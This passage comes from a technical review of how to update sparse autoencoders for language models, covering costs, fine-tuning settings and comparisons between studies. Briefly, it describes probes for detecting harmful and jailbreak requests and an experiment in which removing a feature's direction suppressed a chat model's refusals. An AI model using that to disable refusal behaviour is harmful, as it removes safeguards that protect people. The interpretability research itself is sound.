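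Compression can reduce storage further, but it may change which features the SAE learns. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained SAEs on original and compressed activations, with the same random seed and token order, and counted how many of the original features had a close match in the new dictionary. On GPT-2 small, rounding to 4 bits with a single scale per token left 15.6% of features with a match, compared with 23% when only the seed changed. Standardising each entry of the activation vector across tokens before rounding raised the figure to 38%, with files of the same size.

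Reconstruction error would not have revealed these losses. Among the better formats, the share of matched features ranged from 37.6% to 60.6%, while unexplained variance stayed between 13.55% and 13.61%. Yeung used small models and short training runs, so the percentages may not carry over to larger SAEs. A warm start hardly needs compression, because 82 GB fits on an ordinary disk.

A team can also avoid storage by training on activations as the model produces them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The researchers would still generate activations during training if they knew the right training settings in advance. A short warm start that reuses the old settings fits this case well.

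### Trial runs and labels

A team that trains from scratch often has to try several values of the sparsity penalty. Every run can reuse the same stored activations, so only the training compute grows with the number of runs. In the example, five runs would need 7 + 5 × 6.4, or about 39 GFLOP per token. A warm start that needs only one run would use about 470 times less compute.

That comparison may overstate the advantage of the warm start. A team that still has the old settings can also reuse them when training from scratch, and if the new activations need a different penalty, both options require a search. But the search uses far fewer tokens with a warm start. Ten trials of 5 million tokens total 50 million, a sixteenth of one run from scratch.

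Labelling can cost more than all this compute. *FADE* (2025), a study of automatic feature descriptions, assumed a price of $1 an hour for renting an A100 GPU. At that price, the 30-hour run from scratch would cost $30. The cost of labels depends heavily on the method and the language model that writes them:

- In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a label that GPT-4o-mini revised over four rounds cost $0.006, which was 34 times as much as a single attempt. For 131,072 features, that means about $790 with revisions and $23 without.
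- *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates $65 with GPT-4o-mini, or $1,088 with GPT-4o, to describe every feature of an SAE with about 25,000. The larger dictionary would cost about $340 or $5,700.
- *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 on labels for 540 features and $45 on scoring them. At those rates, 131,072 features would cost $1,200 to label and $10,900 to score.

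Language model prices change quickly, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. In the last example, scoring a label cost nine times as much as writing it. A maintainer who fine-tunes an SAE and then scores every old label on the new activations would save only a tenth of the cost of writing and scoring new ones. Scoring a sample would save more, since 1,000 labels would cost about $83 to score and show roughly what share of the old labels still fit. After training from scratch, the maintainer can also score only a sample, but must first write new labels for every feature they want to use. Yeung's 23% suggests that not many of these labels could be copied from the old dictionary, although the figure rose to 42% with ten times as much training.

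Automatic labelling also uses GPU time, because the team has to run the SAE over a large amount of text to find examples that activate each feature strongly. *FADE* reports 4,920 GPU hours for this step across all its experiments. A warm start still requires this step, because checking an old label also requires examples from the new activations.

These prices exclude human work. If people have checked many labels by hand, redoing that work for a new dictionary could cost far more than training it.

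### Repeated updates and the original run

All the ratios so far exclude the compute used to train the original SAE. This is correct if the SAE already exists, because that compute can't be recovered. If an old SAE is available, ten updates take 50 million tokens by warm start and 8 billion from scratch.

The advantage of fine-tuning shrinks if it can't continue indefinitely. Suppose errors build up and the team trains every tenth version from scratch. Ten updates then take 845 million tokens, with 800 million for the full run and 45 million for the nine warm starts. That is about 9.5 times fewer than training all ten from scratch, and nearly all of the tokens go to the one full run. A team that plans for many updates therefore gains more from making the fine-tuned SAEs last longer than from shortening each fine-tuning run.

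If no base-model SAE exists yet, the tokens needed to train it count toward the total for fine-tuning. A team that needs an SAE only for a chat model would then use 805 million tokens to train a base-model SAE and fine-tune it, compared with 800 million to train one directly on the chat model, so fine-tuning would save nothing. If the team needs both SAEs, fine-tuning brings the total to 805 million tokens, about half the 1.6 billion needed to train both from scratch. For the base model and ten later versions, the totals are 850 million and 8.8 billion.

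*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes starting a larger model's SAE from the transferred weights of a smaller model's SAE, which can halve the compute needed to train the larger one. If a team trains the smaller SAE only for this purpose, the compute used to train it has to be subtracted from the saving.

Public SAEs are the clearest case in which the original training compute has already been spent, because someone else trained them. Large private SAEs are similar once they exist. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of activations from the GPT-4o base model, 170 times as many as in the Mistral example. The researchers then applied it to later versions of the model without training a new one for each.

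### Suites that cover every layer

Many analyses need an SAE at every layer. For a 7B model with 32 layers, one full pass supplies all the activations and takes about 14 GFLOP per token. Training the 32 SAEs takes another 206 GFLOP per token. The total of about 220 is more than 16 times the compute needed for the single SAE. On the GPU assumed earlier, this takes 490 hours for 800 million tokens and three hours for 5 million, so the ratio is still 160.

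Reading activations takes half the compute for one SAE but less than 7% for the suite, if the team reads all the layers in one pass. If the team runs the model separately for each layer, total compute roughly doubles. Storage for the run from scratch grows to about 420 TB, and the suite has 4.2 million features to label.

Actual suites are much larger. Gemma Scope covers every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Including versions at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The activations for 8 billion tokens at a single location in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes.

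The project used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3's training is usually estimated at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the project used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, or nearly 6,000 times as much as the run from scratch in the Mistral example. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, training an SAE with 131,000 features on one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

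McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. They reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over 1 trillion parameters. The suite covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes tools that read several layers at once, and the number of weights in these tools grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, the team started training them from the finished single-layer tools. Every tool in the suite also has a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model. Training the chat versions from scratch, with the same budgets as the originals, would have roughly doubled the training compute.

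Another way to reduce compute is to train fewer SAEs. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) measures the angles between activations at different layers, groups neighbouring layers whose activations point in similar directions, and trains one SAE per group on activations from all its layers. If collecting activations takes A compute and training one SAE takes T, sorting L layers into G groups reduces the total from A + LT to A + GT.

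Sharing each SAE across a group of layers reduced total compute on three Pythia models by 42.5% (160 million parameters), 53.3% (410 million) and 53.7% (1 billion). Unexplained variance was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with one SAE per layer. Splicing the grouped SAEs into the 1-billion-parameter model raised its loss by 6.4%, while smaller SAEs at every layer, trained with the same total compute, raised it by 8.1%. If compute is limited, sharing full-sized SAEs between layers therefore seems better than shrinking them.

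Grouping also leaves fewer dictionaries to label and fewer to fine-tune at each later update, so combining it with a warm start would save more than either alone. Ghilardi and colleagues did not test grouped SAEs after a change to the model. Further training may alter some layers more than others, so a maintainer should measure the angles again before fine-tuning the old groups.

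## Fine-tuning the whole dictionary

The cost estimates assumed that a short warm start can produce an SAE about as good as one trained from scratch. The main published comparisons support this for reconstruction and one detection task. There is less evidence on what the features mean afterwards, and nobody has worked out the best settings for the run.

### Setting up the run

Full fine-tuning minimises the same loss as the original training, so most settings can come from the original run. A few need a decision.

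The fine-tuning text should resemble what people will use the tool on. For a chat model, that means conversations in the model's own chat format, including answers the model generated. The Mistral-7B SAE was fine-tuned on the chat model's activations, but these came from 5 million tokens of the Pile rather than from conversations in the chat format.

The next step is to rescale the activations, because the old settings only suit the old scale. If activations become twice as long, the squared error quadruples but an L1 penalty only doubles, so the old λ gives the penalty half its former weight relative to the error. A penalty on the number of active features stays the same, so its relative weight falls to a quarter. Dividing the new activations by a constant that restores the original average length avoids this. McDougall and colleagues normalised the activations for Gemma Scope 2 this way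 so they could use the same settings across layers.

Public SAEs often have the scaling constant built into their weights so users can feed in raw activations. If the original team divided activations by c, the published offsets and thresholds are typically c times their values during training. Before fine-tuning with the original settings, the maintainer should divide the offsets and thresholds by c, and divide the new activations by their own scaling constant.

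The learning rate needs a short warm-up. Adam sets the size of each update from running averages of past gradients. Those averages are rarely published with an SAE, so they start from zero and are unreliable for the first few hundred steps. Warm-up keeps the early updates small, which limits the damage to the old weights. The Mistral researchers used the original learning rate, raised it from zero over the first 5% of the run, and lowered it back to zero over the last 20%. In a run of 19,500 steps, that is about 980 steps of warm-up and 3,900 of decay. Ghilardi and colleagues used a third of their original rate when they moved SAEs between layers. Neither team compared several rates, so both are worth trying on a small sample.

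Training from scratch often begins with almost no sparsity penalty and raises it gradually, because a strong penalty can switch features off before they have learned anything. A warm-started SAE already has useful features, and temporarily removing the penalty would let them activate on far too many tokens. The Mistral researchers therefore kept the old L1 coefficient throughout.

L0 can still drift during the run. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used a simple correction for this. At each step, the training code multiplies the penalty by 0.999 if L0 is below the target and by 1.001 otherwise. Over 1,000 steps this can change the penalty by a factor of up to 2.7. McDougall and colleagues built the target L* into the penalty itself:

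λ (2 / L*) (L0 − L*)²

Here L0 is the number of features active on a token. The penalty grows when the SAE uses too many or too few features. TopK SAEs need neither method.

Batch size determines how many updates a given amount of text provides. The Mistral researchers used small batches and got 19,500 updates from 5 million tokens, whereas Ghilardi and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens and needed 100 million tokens for a similar number, about 24,400. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so the number of updates limits how far an SAE's weights can move from their old values. Small batches may partly explain why so few tokens were enough on Mistral.

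Both teams trained for a fixed number of tokens. A maintainer can do better by setting aside some new text, regularly measuring L0, unexplained variance and added loss on it, and ending the run when these barely improve. The learning rate should still decay before the end, because Karvonen found this important in short runs. If the tool also has to work on the original text, the maintainer should test it on that text at the same intervals.

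The held-out text should include more than one format. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) tried fine-tuning an SAE for physics with several passes over only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. The SAE improved on other physics papers but got worse on physics questions written as instructions, probably because it learned the papers' style as well as their subject.

The published settings differ a good deal:

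| Setting | Mistral-7B, base to chat | Pythia-160M, layer to layer | Gemma v1 2B, general text to physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The Pile | The Pile | Web text selected for physics |
| Tokens available | 5 million | 500 million | 13.9 million |
| Tokens per batch | 256 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Updates | 19,500 | 24,400 at the first checkpoint, 122,000 in all | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | Same as in original training | 0.00001 (originally 0.00003) | 0.00005 |
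| Sparsity coefficient | Same as in original training | Same as in original training | Eight values tried |

Another option is feature resampling, which resets some features to random values before the run. Results from Google DeepMind, described below, are evidence against using it by default.

### How far the Mistral result goes

The fine-tuned Mistral SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with similar spliced loss, explained variance and mean squared error. Its L0 was notably lower, meaning it used fewer active features, so it was slightly better on these measures. This was the researchers' first attempt, and they had not tuned the settings.

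Much of the improvement probably comes from better reconstruction of very large activations. The old SAE reconstructed these outliers badly, and the evaluation of the fine-tuned SAE included them. Five million tokens contain around 11,000 outliers, which is plenty for an SAE to learn the few directions involved. Learning those directions alone would have improved every reported metric. Without results that exclude outliers, we can't tell how much the fine-tuned SAE improved on ordinary tokens.

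The old SAE also transferred well before fine-tuning, apart from the outliers. The researchers did not report fine-tuning an SAE for the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where zero-shot transfer had failed. An SAE that initially fits the new activations much worse may need more than 5 million tokens.

The researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned SAE's features were as interpretable as those of the SAE trained from scratch, and they warned that it would be less useful if they weren't. They did not evaluate the fine-tuned SAE on chat-formatted text, where both original SAEs had done worse. They also did not run it on the base model again, so the experiment does not measure forgetting.

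### Google DeepMind's comparison of chat SAEs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of making SAEs for a chat model. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the existing Gemma Scope SAEs had done worse than they hoped. The team had trained Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs on the chat model's activations over pretraining text formatted as user prompts. This training data included none of the model's answers, so the SAEs might have missed features that matter mainly in conversation.

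Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone, and fine-tuning existing ones on chat data. They also varied the fine-tuning in four ways:

- They started from either the base-model SAEs or the earlier chat-model SAEs.
- They started some runs from a checkpoint saved before the end of the original training, so that the total number of training steps matched that of the chat-model SAEs.
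- They reset different proportions of the features to random values.
- They added the prompts used to train the harmfulness probes to the fine-tuning text, with different numbers of repeats.

Unless the total training steps are matched, the fine-tuned SAE has had more training than the one it is compared with, and any improvement could come from the extra steps rather than the chat text.

To compare the SAEs, Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen in training. These probes used between 1 and 50 SAE features. The baseline was a dense probe, which reads the whole activation directly. Its AUROC on the test prompts was above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than a 99.9% chance of getting a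 higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Training on rollouts improved the SAE probes, but Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference between fine-tuning on the rollouts and training from scratch with them. The starting point, the matched steps, resampling and the added probe prompts made no clear difference to the probing scores either. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe. Training from scratch on chat data didn't close the gap either, so the warm start probably didn't cause it. A maintainer who only needs to detect one known property should consider a probe before updating an SAE.

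Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see how much information about harmfulness the SAEs had lost. On unfamiliar prompts, probes using the original SAE scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations. With a fine-tuned SAE the gap was 0.039, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Fine-tuning seems to have been better at collecting the relevant information into single features than at preserving information that the old SAE discarded.

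Resampling mattered more for interpretability. Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then predict how strongly the feature would activate on new text. Each feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the average gave more weight to features that were active more often. Without resampling, fine-tuning from the base-model SAEs gave slightly better scores than fine-tuning from the earlier chat-model SAEs. With resampling, the fine-tuned SAEs could score below the original chat-model SAEs.

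Resampling is meant to free up features for new concepts when an old dictionary has none to spare. Smith and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower because a reset feature has only the short fine-tuning run to learn, while the feature it replaces had the full original training. Since resampling did not improve the probing scores either, there is little reason to use it by default. Resetting features that never activate on the new text would be safer, though the team did not test this.

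Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. They found no differences between the methods in a noisy test, which is weaker evidence than showing that the methods are equally good, and they say a larger probing dataset might reveal a difference. Still, if the methods differ by too little to detect, the one that needs the least compute is a sensible default.

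### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues applied this recommendation to a whole collection of SAEs. They took user prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public sets of conversations, and generated answers with the corresponding Gemma 3 chat models. They then fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on these rollouts. They report that starting from the base-model SAEs made training converge faster and gave them better control over sparsity. It also lets users directly compare the base and fine-tuned versions of an SAE.

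The technical paper gives no figures for these benefits. It does not report how many tokens the chat fine-tuning used or give separate reconstruction or interpretability scores for the chat-model SAEs. The general evaluations use pretraining text. Gemma Scope 2 shows that a large team considered warm starts good enough for a public release, but anyone who uses its chat SAEs should measure their accuracy on chat text first.

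The *DLM-Scope* results for Dream-7B suggest that some layers may not need fine-tuning. A maintainer with a suite of SAEs can run the zero-shot test at each layer and fine-tune only the SAEs that fail it.

McDougall and colleagues also used warm starts for tools that read several layers at once, such as the crosscoder, an SAE whose features can each help reconstruct activations at more than one layer. They first tried combining features from the finished single-layer SAEs into one dictionary, but it was full of near-duplicates because the same concept often has a feature at several layers.

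To solve this, they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest. Training had encouraged each SAE to place its most important features first, so they selected features from the beginning of each dictionary. For each selected feature, they found the most similar features in later layers and excluded them. They measured similarity as the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder weights, which is large when the later feature would respond to what the earlier one adds.

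The combined dictionary still activated too many features per token. Forcing L0 down at once could have destabilised training, so the team set the first target near the combined L0 of the selected features and lowered it over 50,000 steps. The crosscoder's directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good starting point. Lowering L0 gradually would also suit a data update in which the old SAE activates far more features on the new text than the maintainer wants.

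### Warm starts between layers

The clearest evidence on how much training a warm start needs comes from moving SAEs between layers. Ghilardi and colleagues trained an SAE from scratch on 1 billion tokens at each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They then fine-tuned copies of these SAEs on the next layer (forward transfer) or the previous layer (backward transfer), and saved a checkpoint every 100 million tokens.

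They scored the results on the scale where 0 is the neighbour's SAE without fine-tuning and 1 is an SAE trained from scratch. After 100 million tokens, a tenth of the full training, the median score was 0.95 for forward transfer and 0.94 for backward transfer. After 500 million tokens, both medians were about 0.97, so most of the benefit came in the first 100 million. Some fine-tuned SAEs did better than those trained from scratch, with a highest score of 1.10.

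The lowest scores were 0.49 for forward transfer into layer 6 and 0.43 for backward transfer into layer 5. At those two layers, the neighbour's SAE was already almost as good as one trained from scratch, which makes the score unreliable, so the low values don't mean that fine-tuning failed.

Ghilardi and colleagues propose training every second SAE from scratch and starting the others from a neighbour. For L layers, N tokens per full run, and a warm start that takes a fraction r of those tokens, the total is

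(L/2) N + (L/2) rN = (L/2) N (1 + r)

Training every SAE from scratch takes LN tokens, so the saving is (1 − r)/2. For the 12 layers of Pythia-160M:

| Method | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from scratch | 12 billion | 0 | 12 billion | 0% |
| Half warm-started, 500 million tokens each | 6 billion | 3 billion | 9 billion | 25% |
| Half warm-started, 100 million tokens each | 6 billion | 0.6 billion | 6.6 billion | 45% |

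Forward transfer reduced total training steps by a reported 42%, and backward transfer by a reported 46%. By the same formula, these reductions would correspond to about 160 million and 80 million tokens per warm start.

The saving cannot exceed 50%, because half the SAEs still need full training. Starting each SAE from the one before it would save more. One full run followed by 11 warm starts of 100 million tokens each would take 2.1 billion tokens, saving more than 82%. Ghilardi and colleagues did not test this approach, and errors could build up from one SAE to the next.

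Their other tests gave no sign that the warm-started features were worse overall. Human raters judged 32 features from each SAE and found similar proportions interpretable. The transferred SAEs also did better than those trained from scratch on tests of whether their most important features explain the model's behaviour on three simple tasks. Backward transfer gave better reconstruction than forward transfer, but forward transfer scored higher on a measure of how directly the features affect the next token.

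Transfer involving the last layer needs more care. The SAE that Ghilardi and colleagues moved back from the last layer had much less in common with one trained from scratch than their other transferred SAEs did. They also warn that a warm-started SAE may keep old features where one trained from scratch would have learned new, layer-specific ones. Any warm start carries this risk, and average reconstruction may not reveal it.

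### Specialised SAEs for rare concepts

Sometimes the model hasn't changed, but the maintainer needs better coverage of one subject. A random sample of text contains too little about it, and the maintainer may have only a few relevant documents. Muhamed and colleagues use those documents to search a large collection for similar text, then fine-tune a general SAE on the results.

For physics, they used the 9,200-token sample mentioned earlier to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared three ways of choosing the text. One searches for shared words. Another, called dense retrieval, compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can find relevant pages that use different vocabulary. The third, TracIn, ranks text found by either search by how much training on it should improve the SAE on the original sample. It estimates this by comparing the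 gradients of the SAE's loss on the retrieved text and on the sample.

Muhamed and colleagues then fine-tuned a public SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma v1 2B on each selection. As a control, they fine-tuned the same SAE on the full web collection to measure how much of any improvement came from more training alone. With similar numbers of active features, the SAEs fine-tuned on the selections all had lower spliced loss on physics papers than the control. TracIn did slightly better than dense retrieval, which did better than keyword search.

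The word search also did poorly on physics questions written as instructions, probably because it tended to return pages with the same wording as the sample. Since TracIn added little, dense retrieval alone is a reasonable choice for most updates.

The SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text also covered many more of the infrequent tokens in the physics papers than the control did, and these were often physics terms. Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens whose probability was raised most by at least one feature. This evidence is indirect, because a feature can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

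Muhamed and colleagues tested practical use on a classifier that tells professors from nurses in short biographies. It had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They retrieved 8 million tokens using five biographies as examples, fine-tuned the SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, and removed the features most responsible for the gender shortcut. They report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the group the classifier had been least accurate on.

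Even within specialised text, an average loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

L_t = (1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

Here Lᵢ is the SAE's ordinary loss on example i of a batch of N, and t controls how much the worst examples count. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average loss. Suppose a batch has two examples with losses of 1 and 3. The ordinary average gives them equal weight, but with t = 1 the second gets 88% of the weight in the update. At very large t, almost all the weight goes to the worst example.

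The tilted loss improved the detection of rare concepts but made control over individual concepts less precise. It could also make results worse on models where some tokens have very large activations. Those tokens often have the highest loss, so a large t would focus most of the training on them unless the maintainer filters them out first.

With even less data, one can train only part of the SAE. For image generators, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes freezing the encoder and fine-tuning only the decoder, with a limit of 900 stored activation samples per position in some experiments. The same activations still trigger each feature, and only the direction the feature adds can change. This preserves more of the old dictionary than full fine-tuning, but the SAE can't learn to detect a concept that none of its features already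 detect.

### Fine-tuning for a different objective

Two other methods are also called fine-tuning but solve a different problem. They reduce the added loss on the same model and text that the SAE was trained on.

The first changes what the SAE learns to minimise. Ordinary training counts every error in the activation equally, even though some errors hardly affect the model's predictions and others disrupt them. Karvonen trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and changed the loss for only the last 25 million:

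L = ½ [‖x − x̂‖² + α KL]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The factor α is the squared error divided by KL, recalculated for each batch, which makes the two terms equal in size. Karvonen found that they otherwise differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer, so one could dominate the other. Scaling by α also keeps the total near its previous size, so the old sparsity penalty still works.

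This short final stage cut the added loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, at three of four sparsity levels, it matched or beat training with the combined loss from the beginning, in about half the time. The exception was the sparsest SAE, with 20 active features per token, which was still improving when the run ended.

The method can't use stored, shuffled activations, because the model has to process whole texts. Each step requires two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, so each token takes much more compute than in an ordinary warm start.

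Lower added loss did not consistently make the features more useful. Karvonen found that SAEs with an L1 penalty got better at finding single features that match a concept, but worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs improved at removing the correlation, but got worse at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the benefit, so much of the error was simple to correct.

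The other method keeps the SAE fixed and adapts the model to it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) adds small trainable corrections to the model's weight matrices. A matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + AB, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a common way to fine-tune language models with little compute. Chen and colleagues trained the corrections to make the model's predictions with the SAE in place match the original model's predictions without it.

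Fine-tuning the model around the SAE on 15 million tokens cut the loss added by Gemma Scope SAEs by 30 to 55%. This was especially useful with several SAEs in the model at once. With seven SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. For a single SAE, Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE itself with the combined loss worked slightly better and left the model unchanged.

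For the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chen and colleagues changed only the layers after the SAE. The SAE received the same activations as before and reconstructed them with the same error, and the later layers adapted to that error. If an old SAE no longer fits a new model, this method could lower the added loss while leaving the unexplained variance unchanged. The adapted model also differs from the model people use, so conclusions about how its later layers work may not apply to the original.

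The maintainer should therefore first fine-tune the SAE on the new activations with the ordinary loss and check the reconstruction. If the remaining error changes the model's predictions too much, the maintainer can add a short stage with the combined loss, as McDougall and colleagues did for a few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. To see what the new data contributed, the maintainer should compare the old and updated SAEs before that stage, because changing the objective lowers the added loss even when the text and model stay the same.

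## Training from scratch on the new data

A fine-tuned SAE keeps much of its old dictionary, which is the reason to fine-tune but also the main objection to it. The old features already represent concepts from the original text, so few may be available for new concepts. The original team chose the width and sparsity for other data, and flaws in the old features may survive a short fine-tuning run. Training from scratch avoids inheriting these problems, but in the Mistral example it takes roughly 100 times as much compute.

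There is good evidence that an SAE works better when its training text resembles the text people will use it on. But most of that evidence compares SAEs that were all trained from random weights, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on the same text would have worked as well.

### Web text against chat text

In 2024, the Mistral researchers tested how much an SAE's training text matters when the SAE is used on a chat model. They trained two SAEs on a middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on the Pile and one on the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers also put both texts into the model's chat format, so that the Pile SAE would not do worse just because it had not been trained on that format.

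They then checked how well each SAE preserved the refusal direction by comparing mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests before and after reconstruction. The chat-text SAE preserved it much better, even though it used fewer features per token on chat text (57 versus 75 for the Pile SAE).

The difference was larger when the researchers used only a few features from each SAE. They ranked each SAE's features by how differently the features responded to harmful and harmless requests, then fitted a weighted sum of the top few to the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature from the chat-text SAE. In a test on 100 harmful requests, removing the direction of the chat-text SAE's best feature from the model's activations suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

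The two SAEs seem to split harmful content into features differently. The best feature in the chat-text SAE was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, where the model is about to answer. Its closest counterpart in the Pile SAE was often active on harmful words such as "bomb". The researchers explain that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests, so an SAE of this size gains little by using a feature for those requests.

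Two more SAEs, trained on the base version of Qwen, help separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text approximated the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The kind of text also mattered more than the amount, since an SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of users' prompts, without any answers, beat the Pile SAE.

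This result is for one concept in one very small model, so the gap may differ for other concepts. The researchers suggested fine-tuning as a way to get the same benefit with less compute, but did not try it. Google DeepMind later found no systematic difference between fine-tuning on chat data and training from scratch on it, which suggests they were right.

### Training on whole conversations

Training code usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, often 2,048 tokens. A language model computes each activation from all the preceding tokens in the block, so the activations for a conversation can depend on an unrelated document that comes before it.

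In *Breaking the Block* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Li, Ye and colleagues proposed FAST, a method that runs each conversation through the model separately, in the model's own chat format. It still shuffles the resulting activations together before they reach the SAE.

The study tested FAST on seven instruction-following models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It compared FAST with SAEs trained on blocks of the Pile or on blocks made from the same conversations that FAST used. Each SAE trained on about 41 million tokens. All of them began from random weights, so the study doesn't show whether training from scratch is better than fine-tuning an existing SAE.

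The table gives the mean squared errors for SAEs with an L1 penalty at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Special tokens are the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

| Training text | Error on all tokens | Error on special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, in blocks | 4.01 | 36.7 |
| Conversations, in blocks | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| Conversations, one at a time (FAST) | 2.62 | 1.57 |

The abstract's comparison of 0.6468 with 5.1985 comes from the last column of this one setup. Those figures are base-2 logarithms, so the underlying values differ about 23-fold. Most of that difference comes from switching to conversations, which is possible with any training method. On all tokens, that switch reduced the error by 31%, and keeping the conversations separate reduced it by another 6%.

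Separating conversations seems to help on its own. When Li and colleagues limited FAST to the same 2,048 tokens of context as the blocks, JumpReLU SAEs trained with it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had about 35% lower error than those trained on blocks. But on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, L1 SAEs trained on blocks of conversations had lower overall error than those trained with FAST at two of the three layers tested.

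FAST's features were also easier to interpret. For each feature, GPT-4o rated the consistency of the five contexts that activated it most strongly, using a five-point scale. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's features scored 4 or 5, compared with 10.2% for training on blocks of conversations and 7.0% for training on blocks of the Pile. Nearly four fifths of FAST's features still scored below 4, perhaps partly because the training runs were so short.

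Li and colleagues do not list L0, the average number of active features per token, among their evaluation metrics. They used the same sparsity coefficient for every method, but the same coefficient can produce a different L0 on different text. Some of the lower error could therefore come from using more features per token.

Very large activations may also explain part of the result on special tokens. In chat models, these activations tend to occur near the beginning of a text. FAST gives every conversation its own beginning, whereas a block has only one, so a FAST SAE has many more chances to learn these activations. This would be an advantage for a tool that has to work on every token, but we can infer little from it about ordinary tokens.

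FAST does not require random starting weights, so a maintainer who fine-tunes an SAE for a chat model can also process each conversation separately. In two of the models, processing conversations separately took 15 to 21% less training time than using blocks of the Pile.

### SAEs for a single subject

A new SAE can also be trained to specialise in one field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that a general SAE uses most of its features on common patterns and has too few left for any one field. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 49 million tokens. These SAEs had between 16,384 and about 1 million features. They compared them with the general SAEs from Gemma Scope.

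The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity and had consistently better normalised loss scores. They were trained on at most about an eightieth of the tokens used for a Gemma Scope SAE.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the SAEs missed by fitting a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. If the prediction is accurate, the error probably contains directions that the SAE could have learned but didn't. The errors of the Gemma Scope SAEs were more predictable than those of the medical SAEs, which supports the idea that general dictionaries leave out learnable medical features.

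The examples of individual features support the same conclusion. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope features shown alongside them included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Both kinds had labels that predicted their activations well, so a high score for a label doesn't mean the feature is useful to a doctor.

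The gain may be smaller in practice. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format. Some of the improvement may come from learning what exam questions look like, and might not carry over to clinical notes. They also do not describe holding out any of the dataset, so the SAEs may have been tested on text they had trained on, which could have raised their scores.

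They did not fine-tune a Gemma Scope SAE on the same questions, which is the test a maintainer would most want to see. Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would have captured at least part of the gain, since their physics SAEs covered rare physics terms much better after fine-tuning on 13.9 million tokens.

### What an old dictionary can hold back

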